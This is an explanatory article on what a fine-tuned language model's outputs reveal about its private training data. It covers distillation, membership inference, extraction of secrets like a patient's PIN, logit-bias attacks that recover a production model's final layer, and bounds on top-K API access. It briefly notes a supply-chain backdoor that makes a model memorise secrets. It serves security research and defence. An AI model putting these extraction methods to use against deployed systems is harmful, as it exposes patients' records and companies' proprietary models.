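# What a fine-tuned language model's output probabilities reveal about its private training data

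## What might an outsider learn about private fine-tuning from a model's outputs?

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. A company that wants the model for a particular job then fine-tunes it by continuing the training on a much smaller set of its own examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs an instruction with the response the company wants. The examples are often confidential. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) takes as its standard case an organisation that fine-tunes an openly available model on medical, legal or enterprise records.

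The company usually keeps the finished model on its own servers and lets other people send it text. They get back text and sometimes the model's numerical scores. Those outputs depend on the private records, because the records changed the model. An outsider might therefore be able to work backwards from the outputs to the records, or at least to whatever the company gained by using them. Whether that is possible depends largely on what the outsider is trying to get, and researchers use overlapping terms for quite different achievements.

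Suppose a clinic has 8,000 letters that its doctors wrote to patients after blood tests. The clinic downloads an open model (the base model) and fine-tunes it on the letters to draft new ones from lab results. The fine-tuned model is called the teacher because an outsider may train a second model, the student, to imitate it. Neighbouring practices pay to query the teacher, but the letters never leave the clinic.

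### From a prompt to probabilities

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Even Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. Suppose the clinic's model has only five, and someone sends it the prompt "Your blood test shows low".

The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these exponentials (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). The teacher's logit for "iron" is 3, so the token's probability is e³ ≈ 20.1 divided by 31.6, or 0.636.

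| Next token | Base logit | Base probability | Teacher logit | Teacher probability | Teacher log-probability | Teacher probability at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iron | 2.0 | 0.285 | 3.0 | 0.636 | −0.452 | 0.429 |
| sodium | 2.0 | 0.285 | 2.0 | 0.234 | −1.452 | 0.260 |
| glucose | 2.0 | 0.285 | 1.0 | 0.086 | −2.452 | 0.158 |
| platelets | 1.0 | 0.105 | 0.0 | 0.032 | −3.452 | 0.096 |
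| magnesium | 0.0 | 0.039 | −1.0 | 0.012 | −4.452 | 0.058 |

The base model has no preference between iron, sodium and glucose. The clinic sees many anaemic patients, and after fine-tuning "iron" is well ahead.

A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability. It equals the logit minus the logarithm of that total of 31.6, so computing it requires the logits of the whole vocabulary. An outsider who sees only the logits 3.0 and 2.0 can work out that "iron" is about 2.7 times as likely as "sodium", but not how likely either one is.

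The last column shows the effect of temperature, a number T by which the software divides every logit before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, and one below 1 sharpens it. At T = 0.5, the teacher's probability for "iron" rises to 0.865. To write a letter, the software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. It repeats this several hundred times.

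In training, the loss at each position is the negative log-probability of the next token in the text. Fine-tuning makes many small changes to the model's weights to lower this loss on the clinic's letters. If a letter continues with "iron", the loss at that position is 1.254 under the base model and 0.452 under the teacher. Many attacks on private data work by detecting such drops.

### Measuring the gap between two models

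The usual yardstick is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For a true distribution P and an approximation Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

or, in words, the average extra loss from predicting with Q when the tokens really come from P. The unit is the nat, which just means that the logarithm is the natural one. With the teacher as P and the base model as Q, "iron" contributes 0.51 and the other four tokens together contribute −0.20, so the divergence is about 0.31 nats. Swapping the two models gives 0.34, since KL is not symmetric. It is infinite if Q rules out a token that P sometimes produces.

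Total variation distance, which is easier to picture, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. In the example, that event is "the next token is iron", and the distance is 0.636 − 0.285 ≈ 0.35. Pinsker's inequality limits total variation to at most the square root of half the KL divergence, which is 0.39 here.

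Total variation distance and KL divergence treat rare tokens differently, which matters for secrets. If a student model copies its teacher except that it gives "magnesium" a thousandth of the teacher's probability, the total variation distance is only 0.012. The KL divergence is about 0.07 nats, several times larger, because it depends on the ratios between probabilities as well as their differences.

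### Training a student on somebody else's model

The standard way to copy a model is distillation, a term from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). They wanted to compress a large model into a small one that needed less computation, so they trained the small model on the large model's full set of probabilities (its soft labels) instead of the correct answers alone. An attacker can do the same with someone else's model.

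The five tokens show what a soft label adds. Suppose the student starts as a copy of the base model. At temperature 1, the training step changes each of the student's logits in proportion to the target probability minus the student's own. If the attacker sees only that the teacher wrote "iron", the target is 1 for "iron" and 0 for everything else. The step pushes "iron" up by 0.715 and "sodium" and "glucose" down by 0.285 each. With a soft label, the targets are the teacher's probabilities, and the step pushes "iron" up by 0.351, "sodium" down by 0.051 and "glucose" down by 0.199. This one label shows that sodium comes up more than glucose in the clinic's letters. An attacker who saw only text would have to send the same prompt many times to find that out.

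Much of this extra information is in the small probabilities. Hinton and his co-authors give the example of an image classifier that is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but still far more likely to mistake it for a garbage truck than for a carrot. But probabilities close to zero barely affect the training loss, so they raise the temperature of both models during training and return the student's to 1 afterwards. At temperature 2, the teacher's probability for "magnesium" is 0.058 instead of 0.012, which is large enough to affect the loss. In the limit of very high temperatures, this training is equivalent to matching the two models' logits directly, after shifting each set to average zero.

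### Who is asking, and what they already know

From here on, the clinic holds the teacher's weights and the letters. The outsider has neither, but can send queries and get back anything from bare text to a full list of scores. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls an attack black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing about the system beyond its responses, white-box if the attacker knows everything, and gray-box if the attacker's knowledge falls in between. Most attackers in this literature are gray-box, and their extra knowledge helps them a lot. As NIST puts it, "the more the attacker knows, the more they can extract."

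The most ordinary outsider is a customer. In *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Li and Wang (2025) consider a user who sees the teacher model's text and the logits of its tokens. The user already has all or part of either the instruction or the response from a training pair, and wants the other. Li and Wang judge responses to be more valuable in medicine, since symptom descriptions are fairly standard and expert diagnoses are not. At the clinic, such a customer would have a patient's lab results and want the doctor's letter.

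A competitor may have the same access as a customer but want to copy the model. In the threat model of *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), the attacker can make a limited number of queries and uses the answers to train a surrogate that behaves like the target. A rival clinic would be good at this because it knows what realistic lab results look like and can write sensible prompts without having seen any of the letters.

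The provider of the base model knows how that model behaved before fine-tuning, and can therefore see what the fine-tuning changed. If the base model is free to download, so can anyone who knows which one the clinic used. *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) assumes just this position, with full logits from both the teacher and the base model. A dishonest supplier can go further. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026), the attacker has tampered with the model's code, and the tampered code makes the model memorise secrets while the victim trains it on a machine with no outside connection. (Had the clinic used the provider's own cloud service for the fine-tuning, the provider would have received the letters directly and would have nothing to infer.)

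Lastly, the attacker may have supplied some of the training data. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, study a contributor who knows roughly what the fine-tuning is for, does not know the base model and sees only text. Before fine-tuning, this attacker plants examples that make the finished model more likely to reproduce other people's data. A neighbouring practice that supplied 100 of the clinic's 8,000 letters would be in that position. Furukawa and Oprea object that proprietary models often return only text and that outsiders often do not know the base model, which is a reasonable criticism of work that assumes access to logits and a known base model.

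This section considers only what a model reveals about private records because it was fine-tuned on them. The records must therefore not have been in the base model's pretraining data, an assumption that *In-Context Probing* makes explicitly. Otherwise, the fine-tuned model might reproduce a letter that it had learned from the open web. The section also excludes documents that many systems fetch and add to the prompt when they receive a query, since those documents can leak without any fine-tuning.

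### Four goals

**Distribution recovery** means getting a student whose next-token probabilities match the teacher's. The usual measure is KL divergence, averaged over many positions in a set of texts. The choice of texts matters because a student can match the teacher closely on encyclopedia articles and poorly on letters about blood tests.

**Private-value recovery** (PVR) is the share of the teacher's improvement over the base model in some skill that the student recovers. For the clinic, that skill is drafting letters. If 40% of the base model's letters are acceptable, 80% of the teacher's and 70% of the student's, the student has recovered 30 of the teacher's 40 percentage points of improvement, so the PVR is 75%.

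*Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "private value" to mean the task performance that fine-tuning added. A security engineer would more likely take the term to mean a piece of confidential data, such as a PIN. The PVR score does not measure whether such data can be recovered. The paper's main test used no confidential data, since the teacher model learned from GSM8K, a public collection of school mathematics problems. A PVR of 90% would mean that the student model had regained 90% of the improvement in a test score, not that anyone had read 90% of the training data or had a 90% chance of naming a patient's PIN.

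**Example recovery** means reproducing texts from the fine-tuning set. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) distinguishes exact extraction, where the output is a protected training text, from approximate extraction, where the output closely matches one. An attacker may accept any training text or target a particular one. For targeted extraction, *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) assumes the attacker already has the opening of the text. The attacker then gets the model to generate candidate continuations and tries to pick out the true one.

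**Secret recovery** is narrower. Suppose one letter tells a patient, Mrs Adeyemi, that the PIN for her online records is 4471. An attacker who comes up with 4417 has not recovered it. *Secret Stealing Attacks* requires every character to match, and also requires that the attacker be able to confirm the match, because a language model can easily produce a plausible PIN that belongs to no one. The second condition is strict, and how much it matters depends on how many guesses the system allows. If the patient portal allows five attempts, an attacker can get in with a list of five candidates that includes the right one.

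Membership inference has the more modest aim of deciding whether a text the attacker already has was in the training data. NIST describes a simple method, which answers yes if the model's loss on the text falls below a threshold. That answer alone can be damaging. In NIST's example, the data come from a medical study of patients with a rare disease, so learning that someone is in the data reveals that they have the disease. Membership inference also helps with example recovery, since an attacker with many candidate letters needs a way to tell the real ones from the invented ones.

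The terms for these attacks are not settled. NIST separates attacks on the privacy of the model from attacks on the privacy of its data. The first two goals fall into the first category, and the other two, along with membership inference, fall into the second. Zhao and his co-authors also distinguish copying a model's abilities from extracting its training data, but they classify both as "model extraction". A headline saying someone has "extracted" a fine-tuned model could therefore mean almost any of the above.

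### Succeeding at one goal and failing at another

A student model can match its teacher's output distribution almost perfectly overall and still fail to recover a secret. Suppose the rival clinic trains a student and compares it with the teacher at 100,000 token positions. The two match perfectly except at the four digits of Mrs Adeyemi's PIN, where the teacher gives each correct digit a probability of 0.99 and the student spreads its probability evenly over the ten digits. The mismatch is about 2.2 nats per digit, or 8.9 in total. Averaged over all 100,000 positions, it is less than 0.0001 nats, so the student looks like a near-perfect copy. Yet the teacher would complete the PIN correctly 96% of the time, while the student would do so once in 10,000 tries, which is no better than guessing.

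The reverse is just as easy to construct. A relative of Mrs Adeyemi who knows how the clinic words its letters could type the sentence that leads up to the PIN and read the next four digits from the teacher's output. If the teacher has memorised the letter, that one query reveals the PIN. The relative still has no student model, could not draft a letter about anaemia, and knows almost nothing about the teacher's probabilities on any other prompt.

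A competitor who wants only the model's skill doesn't need any patient's data. The competitor can invent 2,000 sets of lab results, have the teacher write the letters, and train a student on them. The student may then draft letters about as well as the teacher does, even if none of those letters resembles one the clinic sent. Someone else might obtain one genuine letter nearly word for word, with a single digit of the PIN wrong. That would count as approximate example recovery and a serious breach of confidence, but it would not reveal the exact PIN, and one letter is far too little to teach a model to write the clinic's letters.

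## What does each kind of access show an attacker?

Suppose an outsider sends the prompt "Your blood test shows low" to the clinic's five-token model. The reply depends on how the clinic has set up its server. The table lists the replies from least to most revealing, with K set to 2 in the top-K rows.

| What the server returns | Reply | What one query reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | iron | "Iron" is a possible next token |
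| Top-2 raw scores | iron 3.0, sodium 2.0 | "Iron" is about 2.7 times as likely as "sodium" |
| Top-2 log-probabilities | iron −0.452, sodium −1.452 | 63.6% for "iron", 23.4% for "sodium", 13.0% for the other three together |
| All logits | 3.0, 2.0, 1.0, 0.0, −1.0 | Every probability |

One sampled word reveals very little, but the outsider can sample repeatedly. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its text interfaces, a single request can return up to 128 replies. In 1,000 replies from the clinic's model, "iron" would appear about 636 times, give or take 15, and "magnesium" about 12 times, give or take 3 or 4. Repeated sampling is therefore a decent way to learn about common tokens but not rare ones, since a token with a probability of one in a million would almost certainly not appear in 1,000 replies.

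The two top-2 rows differ only in the normaliser, the total by which softmax divides. Without it, the outsider can't tell how much probability the three hidden tokens have, and "iron" could have anywhere between 40% and 73%. Commercial services tend to give the normalised version. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) wrote that they knew of no production service that returned raw logits.

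A short list of scores can reveal more than the answer to the query. *What do your logits know?* (2026) trained classifiers on models' output scores to predict attributes that the query was not about. The classifiers beat chance even with only the top 20 scores, and as few as 100 data points were enough. But those attributes concern the query, not the fine-tuning records.

Some servers also score text that the outsider supplies. For "Your blood test shows low magnesium", such a server returns a log-probability for each word, including the −4.452 for "magnesium", which is not visible with top-2 access. An outsider could submit 10,000 versions of a sentence, each with a different PIN, and see which gets the highest probability. This access also helps with membership inference, which usually needs the model's loss on a complete text.

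Until 2023, OpenAI's users could ask for the prompt back along with its log-probabilities, but the company then blocked that combination, as Carlini and colleagues note. OpenAI now gives log-probabilities only for tokens that the model writes. An outsider can still recover some of a letter's log-probabilities by sending its first word, then its first two words, and so on, each time looking for the true next word among the returned scores. If the true word isn't listed, the outsider learns only that it is no more likely than the last word on the list.

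### From next-token scores to whole letters

An attacker with prompt-only access sees next-token scores on texts it supplies but never sees text the teacher generates, which requires generation access. The theory in Nie and colleagues covers prompt-only access, and they treat generation access as stronger. An experimenter can keep the two kinds of access separate by feeding the teacher a fixed set of texts, but a company that accepts arbitrary prompts will find this much harder.

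The outsider sends "Your blood test shows low", sees that "iron" has the highest score, adds it to the prompt and sends the longer text to get the next token. After 300 rounds the outsider has a 300-token letter, the same letter the teacher would generate if its software always chose the most likely token. With the top K log-probabilities, the outsider can instead sample each token from the list, which comes close to ordinary sampling. Nie and colleagues call this autoregressive logit access and rank it, along with generation, among the stronger forms of access.

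This is a wasteful way to get a letter, since the server has to process the whole text again for every word. If the prompt has 200 tokens, the 300 queries contain about 105,000 input tokens in total. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists a price of $2 per million input tokens for GPT-6.1 Sol, one of its 2026 models, so the letter would cost only about 21 cents. To limit outsiders to prompt-only access, a company would have to refuse half-written replies or severely restrict the number of queries.

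### What the base model adds

An outsider who has downloaded the base model can run it on any text and read all its logits. If the outsider also has the teacher's full logits, subtracting the base model's logits from them shows what the fine-tuning changed. For the blood-test prompt, the logit for "iron" rose by 1, "sodium" stayed the same, and the other three fell by 1 each. The teacher's logits alone can't show this, since "iron" might have come first only because it usually does in English.

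Under top-K access, the base model also helps with the tokens the server hides. If the base model gives a hidden token a very low score, the teacher probably does too. Nie and colleagues turn this into a bound by assuming that fine-tuning raised no hidden token's logit by more than some margin. The attacker can estimate the margin from the visible tokens but can't check it on the hidden ones. In their experiments, the assumption suited mild fine-tuning but failed after aggressive fine-tuning, so it is least reliable where the private data changed the model most.

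The attacker doesn't always need the exact base model for comparison. Li, Wang and colleagues assume only that the attacker can run a reasonably capable open model, such as Gemma-7B or LLaMA-2-7B, although their attack works better with the true base model.

### What the main services return in late 2026

OpenAI still documents an option for log-probabilities in its October 2026 reference, with up to 20 alternatives at each position, but warns that support varies by model. The strongest models are losing this option. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, supports neither log-probabilities nor a custom temperature, so its users see only the generated text.

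It is less clear whether OpenAI's other recent models return log-probabilities, because the release notes don't mention them. In a thread on the company's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported getting them from several models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 after switching off reasoning, the extra text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Some requests for more than one alternative crashed, though. Other GPT-5 models returned an error message that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Model guidance* states that users cannot switch reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Sol, so that model probably doesn't return log-probabilities either.

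OpenAI is winding down the service that lets customers fine-tune its models. It closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from its remaining customers on 6 January 2027. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, including their fine-tuned versions, will shut down on 14 January. The API reference makes no exception for fine-tuned models when it describes the options for returning token probabilities, so a customer's fine-tuned GPT-4.1 presumably returns the probabilities of its top 20 tokens until the shutdown.

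Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, has extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for existing customers and promised to keep fine-tuned models running after the base models retire. In August 2025, Microsoft listed log-probabilities and logit bias, which lets users raise or lower chosen tokens' logits, as unsupported for its reasoning models. The reference for LangChain, a software library for calling AI services, describes an option for Google's models that returns the top 1 to 20 candidate tokens at each step.

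The broadest check came a year earlier, in 2025, when Li, Wang and colleagues examined whether 14 vendors' documentation offered token scores and whether their services actually returned any. All except Replicate offered scores, but only eight returned them: OpenAI, Azure, Together AI, Hugging Face, DeepInfra, Anyscale, Novita and OpenRouter. Google, xAI, Anthropic, Groq and Fireworks returned none. Li's group call the scores logits, but they were most likely log-probabilities, based on what Carlini and colleagues found.

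Li and colleagues conclude that their attack is a practical concern, citing both the 13 vendors and the eight. The eight are the better evidence, because an attacker can use only the scores that a vendor actually returns. Six of the eight mainly host open-weight models, the kind a company like the clinic would fine-tune. But the survey does not show what the clinic's own customers would see. A company that runs a model on its own servers can choose what to return, and one that rents a model from a host may give customers a web page that shows only the finished letter.

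### How output scores gave away a model's final layer

In early 2024, the number of scores on the list mattered less than it seemed, because users could choose which tokens appeared there. Carlini and colleagues worked out how to do this with logit bias, and Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) did so independently in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

Suppose the clinic's server shows the top two log-probabilities and the outsider wants the score for "magnesium". Adding 10 to its logit raises it from −1 to 9, ahead of "iron" at 3. Their log-probabilities now differ by 6, whatever the normaliser is. Subtracting the 10 gives −4, the original difference between the two logits. At the time, OpenAI showed five scores, so the outsider could use one token as the reference and measure four others with each query. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens took 25,000 queries per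 prompt.

With enough full logit vectors, an outsider can learn about the model's internal structure. A typical language model condenses the prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden vector, h. Its final layer is a matrix W with one row per token, and the logits are

z = Wh

In the clinic's toy model, the hidden vector h has two numbers, and the rows of W are (2, 1) for iron, (1, 1) for sodium, (1, 0) for glucose, (1, −1) for platelets and (0, −1) for magnesium. The blood-test prompt produces h = (1, 1), so the logit for "iron" is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 and the others are 2, 1, 0 and −1, as before. A second prompt with h = (1, −1) gives the logits 1, 0, 1, 2 and 1. A third with h = (2, 0) gives 4, 2, 2, 2 and 0, which are the logits from the first two prompts added together.

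Every logit vector is a weighted sum of the two columns of W. Each vector has five entries, but the vectors never span more than two dimensions, however many prompts the outsider tries. If the columns of a matrix Q are n of these logit vectors, then Q = WH, where the columns of H are the corresponding hidden vectors. The rank of Q, meaning the number of linearly independent columns, cannot exceed the number of entries in each hidden vector h. An outsider can therefore find that number by collecting logit vectors until new ones stop adding dimensions.

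Rounding errors keep real vectors from being exactly dependent, so Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent directions and gives the size of each. They then looked for the point where the sizes drop sharply. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model whose hidden vector has 2,048 entries, that point came at 2,047. Their estimates of the hidden vector's length were off by at most one for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

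The same decomposition recovers W itself, but only up to multiplication by an unknown square matrix. More queries can't remove that uncertainty, because doubling every entry of W and halving every entry of h, for example, would leave the logits unchanged.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on its commercial models. They recovered the final layers of two small models, ada and babbage, for about $4 and $12, and found hidden sizes of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate for the same model. The collapse in their data came between 4,600 and 4,650, but they reasonably guessed 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only push the count up.

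Google and OpenAI changed their services before either paper appeared. In a post with the same title as their paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini's group say they notified the affected companies in December 2023, and that both companies later restricted the use of logit bias and log-probabilities together. OpenAI made its change on 3 March 2024. In a forum thread titled *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a user noticed that from about 4 March the list of top log-probabilities could have 20 entries instead of 5, but users could no longer move a token on or off the list by biasing it.

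The change made the attack take more queries but didn't rule it out. Even without scores, an outsider can keep raising a token's bias until the model picks it, and the bias needed reveals the gap between that token's logit and the highest one. The best version of this took Carlini and colleagues 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when scores were available. Removing logit bias is the stronger defence, and Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it. OpenAI still lists the option, but Anthropic had never offered it and was not vulnerable.

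These attacks recovered parameters, not training data. W is the same for every prompt, and knowing it would not reveal any text from the clinic's letters. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer. They also saw no obvious way to recover the layers beneath it, because the linear algebra does not work on their nonlinear steps.

Finlayson and colleagues describe a shortcut that is more useful for private fine-tuning. Once an outsider has collected enough full vectors to span the space, a few scores from an output determine the rest. In the toy model, the logits for "iron" and "sodium" determine the other three. For a model the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimate that this reduces the number of queries needed for a full output from 25,000 to about 800.

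The space can also identify the base model. Different models' logits occupy different spaces, so Finlayson and colleagues propose using the space as a signature. If the clinic's fine-tuning changed only the layers before W, the teacher's logits would still lie in the base model's space, and an outsider could find the match by testing a few popular open models. If fine-tuning changed W, even slightly, the logits may no longer lie in that space.

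## How much of the next-token distribution do the top scores leave unknown?

When the clinic's server returned raw scores of 3 for "iron" and 2 for "sodium" and hid the other three tokens, "iron" could have had any probability from 40% to 73%. Nie and colleagues work out how wide this range is in general. They gather every distribution consistent with the visible scores into what econometricians call an identified set. Every distribution in the set would have produced the same reply, so the outsider can't determine from that reply alone which one is the teacher's.

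### How wide the set is

Let V be the size of the vocabulary and K the number of visible tokens. Call e raised to a token's logit its weight, and let Z_A be the sum of the K visible weights. The lowest visible logit is τ. A hidden token can't have a logit above τ, or it would be on the list, so its weight is somewhere between 0 and exp(τ). There are V − K hidden tokens, and their weights therefore add up to some Y between 0 and (V − K)exp(τ). Their share of the probability is

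t = Y / (Z_A + Y)

This share grows with Y, so its largest possible value is

U_K = (V − K)exp(τ) / (Z_A + (V − K)exp(τ))

U_K is also the diameter of the identified set, meaning the largest total variation distance between any two of its members. Take two members whose hidden tokens have total probabilities t and s, with t at least as large as s. The visible tokens keep the same proportions in both, so their probabilities differ by t − s in total. The hidden tokens' probabilities differ by at most t + s, which happens when the two members favour entirely different hidden tokens. Total variation is half the sum of these differences, so it is at most t, and t is at most U_K. Two members are exactly U_K apart: one gives the hidden tokens nothing and the other gives each of them as much as τ allows. (Softmax never gives a token exactly zero, so strictly speaking the empty case is a limit.)

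Suppose V = 10, K = 3 and the visible logits are 2, 1 and 0. The visible weights are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so Z_A is 11.11. Since τ = 0, each of the seven hidden tokens can have a weight of up to 1, and U_K = 7/18.11 ≈ 0.39. At one extreme, the hidden tokens have negligible probability and the visible tokens have 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. At the other, the visible tokens have 40.8%, 15.0% and 5.5%, and each hidden token also has 5.5%. Any single distribution the attacker guesses is at least half the diameter, or about 0.19, from one of these extremes.

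With the same three scores but the 151,936-token vocabulary of Qwen3-0.6B, the hidden tokens could together weigh 151,933, against 11 for the visible ones, and U_K rises to 0.9999. It is this high because the formula allows every hidden token, however obscure, to be as likely as the third-best token. For U_K to drop to one half, the lowest visible token would have to be about 150,000 times less likely than all the visible tokens together. That can happen where the next token is almost certain, but not where several words are plausible.

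### What log-probabilities add

Log-probabilities remove most of this uncertainty because they include the normaliser. If each of the seven hidden tokens in the small example has a logit of −1, the server reports log-probabilities of −0.616, −1.616 and −2.616, which correspond to 54.0%, 19.9% and 7.3%. These add up to 81.2%, so the attacker knows that the hidden tokens together have the remaining 18.8%.

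The attacker still doesn't know how the hidden tokens divide the 18.8%. None of them can have more than 7.3%, but three of them could share all 18.8%, or a different three could. These two distributions are 0.188 apart in total variation, so the diameter now equals the hidden probability. Nie and colleagues show that the diameter can never exceed the hidden probability and that, with a real vocabulary, the two are normally equal.

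They measured both quantities on a teacher they made by fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B on school mathematics problems. Over 3,200 prompt positions with K = 20, U_K averaged 0.908, while the hidden tokens' actual probability averaged only 0.176. Showing more scores reduced U_K only modestly, to an average of 0.809 at K = 100. Llama-3.2-1B, which has a smaller vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, gave a U_K of 0.942 at K = 20.

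The 0.908 figure applies to a server that returns raw logits, and Carlini's group knew of no commercial service that did. The 0.176 figure applies to an attacker who gets 20 log-probabilities. If that attacker copies the visible probabilities and spreads the remainder over the hidden tokens in any way, the total variation error can't exceed the hidden probability, which averages about 18 percentage points. Top-20 log-probabilities therefore reveal most of the distribution at a typical position. Both figures assume that users can't move hidden tokens onto the list with logit bias.

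### How real models fill the tail

U_K is a worst case, and real models are far from it. Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, sorted models' logits from highest to lowest and found that they fall roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of their rank:

z₍ᵣ₎ ≈ μ − α ln r

Here z₍ᵣ₎ is the r-th highest logit, and μ and α are fitted separately for each prompt. The average α was between 1.4 and 1.7 in all ten models they tested, from four families. An α of 1.5 means that the token at rank 100 is a thousand times less likely than the top one. Under the law with that α and Qwen's vocabulary, the tokens below rank 20 would together have about 17% of the probability, which is very close to what Nie and colleagues measured.

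An attacker can use this regularity to estimate what the server hides. Narashiman and colleagues kept the top 100 logits, fitted the line to them and extended it over the rest of the vocabulary. Over 39,520 positions in ten books, the average total variation distance between the rebuilt and true distributions was 0.07. With the top 500 logits, it was 0.03. An attacker who can estimate the hidden total can also estimate the normaliser, which nearly removes the difference between raw scores and log-probabilities.

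But the comparison was by rank. The line predicts how likely the 5,000th-ranked token is but doesn't identify that token, so it is little help to someone who needs the probability of a particular hidden word. The ten models were also ordinary pretrained ones, and fine-tuned models might not follow the same line.

### A floor on the KL divergence

Since KL divergence is more sensitive than total variation to errors on rare tokens, Nie and colleagues also ask how small an attacker with raw scores can make the worst-case KL divergence from the teacher. To get a lower bound, they make the attacker's problem easier by allowing only two possibilities. The hidden tokens have either zero probability or the maximum total, U_K, spread evenly among them.

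Suppose the attacker reserves a share s for the hidden tokens. If they really have nothing, the divergence is −ln(1 − s). If they have the maximum, it is

(1 − U_K) ln((1 − U_K)/(1 − s)) + U_K ln(U_K/s)

Reserving more costs the attacker if the tail is empty and helps if it is full, so the best choice of s makes the two divergences equal. Solving for it gives the lower bound

R_bin = ln(1 + U_K(1 − U_K)^((1 − U_K)/U_K))

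In the ten-token example, the attacker should reserve 15%, and the bound is 0.16 nats. The results for the mathematics teacher were much higher:

| K | Mean U_K | R_bin at that U_K (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.984 | 0.652 |
| 10 | 0.970 | 0.626 |
| 20 | 0.908 | 0.538 |
| 50 | 0.858 | 0.484 |
| 100 | 0.809 | 0.437 |

To guarantee a divergence below 0.1 nats, an attacker would need U_K to be about 0.25 or less, and none of these settings comes near that.

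The bound is tight only when U_K is small. There it is close to U_K/e, and Nie and colleagues give a strategy for the attacker whose worst-case loss is about the same. The bound is much looser at large U_K. It can never exceed ln 2 (0.69 nats), the most an attacker can be forced to lose when hedging between only two possibilities. The real identified set also contains distributions that concentrate the hidden probability on some of the hidden tokens, and these can increase the attacker's loss. At U_K = 0.91, the proof shows only that the lowest achievable worst-case loss is between 0.54 and 1.31 nats. At 0.98, the range is 0.64 to 2.42 nats. The exact value is an open problem in the range where real models operate.

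So 0.538 nats is a safe minimum for the worst case when an attacker sees raw scores. It does not apply to an attacker who sees log-probabilities, and it does not predict how far a trained student will be from its teacher.

### When the attacker knows the base model

An outsider who has the base model can narrow the set with the assumption mentioned earlier, that fine-tuning raised no hidden token's logit by more than some margin. Nie and colleagues call the margin ρ. A hidden token's logit then can't exceed either τ or its base logit plus ρ, whichever is lower. Adding up the largest weights that this allows gives a total C_R, and the new diameter is

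U_R = C_R / (Z_A + C_R)

If the base model gives each hidden token in the ten-token example a logit of −3, an attacker using a margin of ρ = 1 concludes that no hidden logit is above −2. C_R is then 7 × e⁻² ≈ 0.95, and the diameter falls from 0.39 to 0.08. But fine-tuning raised the hidden logits by 2, so the teacher's are actually −1. The hidden tokens have 18.8% of the probability, while the attacker concludes that they have at most 8%, so the narrower set excludes the true distribution. A margin of 2 would have been correct and given a diameter of 0.19, while a margin of 3 would have given no improvement over U_K.

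The same thing happened with the mathematics teacher. At K = 20, a margin of 1 cut the average diameter from 0.908 to 0.492, a margin of 2 to 0.573, and a margin of 5 to 0.752. The experimenters had the teacher's full logits, so unlike an attacker they could check the assumption. The median of the largest rise at each position was 4.25. Even the margin of 5 was too small at 21% of positions, and they went back to using U_K for this teacher.

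They describe the fine-tuning as aggressive. It raised the model's test score from 4.0% to 44.6%, but it consisted of 3,000 steps of four problems each, or about 1.6 passes through a training set of 7,473 problems. That is an ordinary amount of fine-tuning, so the assumption probably fails for many companies' models too. The base model is still a useful guide to which hidden tokens are likely, but it can't guarantee much about them.

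### What a bound on one position leaves out

Everything so far concerns one prompt and one next token, but an attacker sends thousands of prompts. Nie and colleagues prove that the answers to some prompts don't help with the others if the attacker chooses all the prompts in advance and nothing connects the teacher's distributions at different positions. The best achievable worst-case average KL divergence is then the average of the values for the separate positions.

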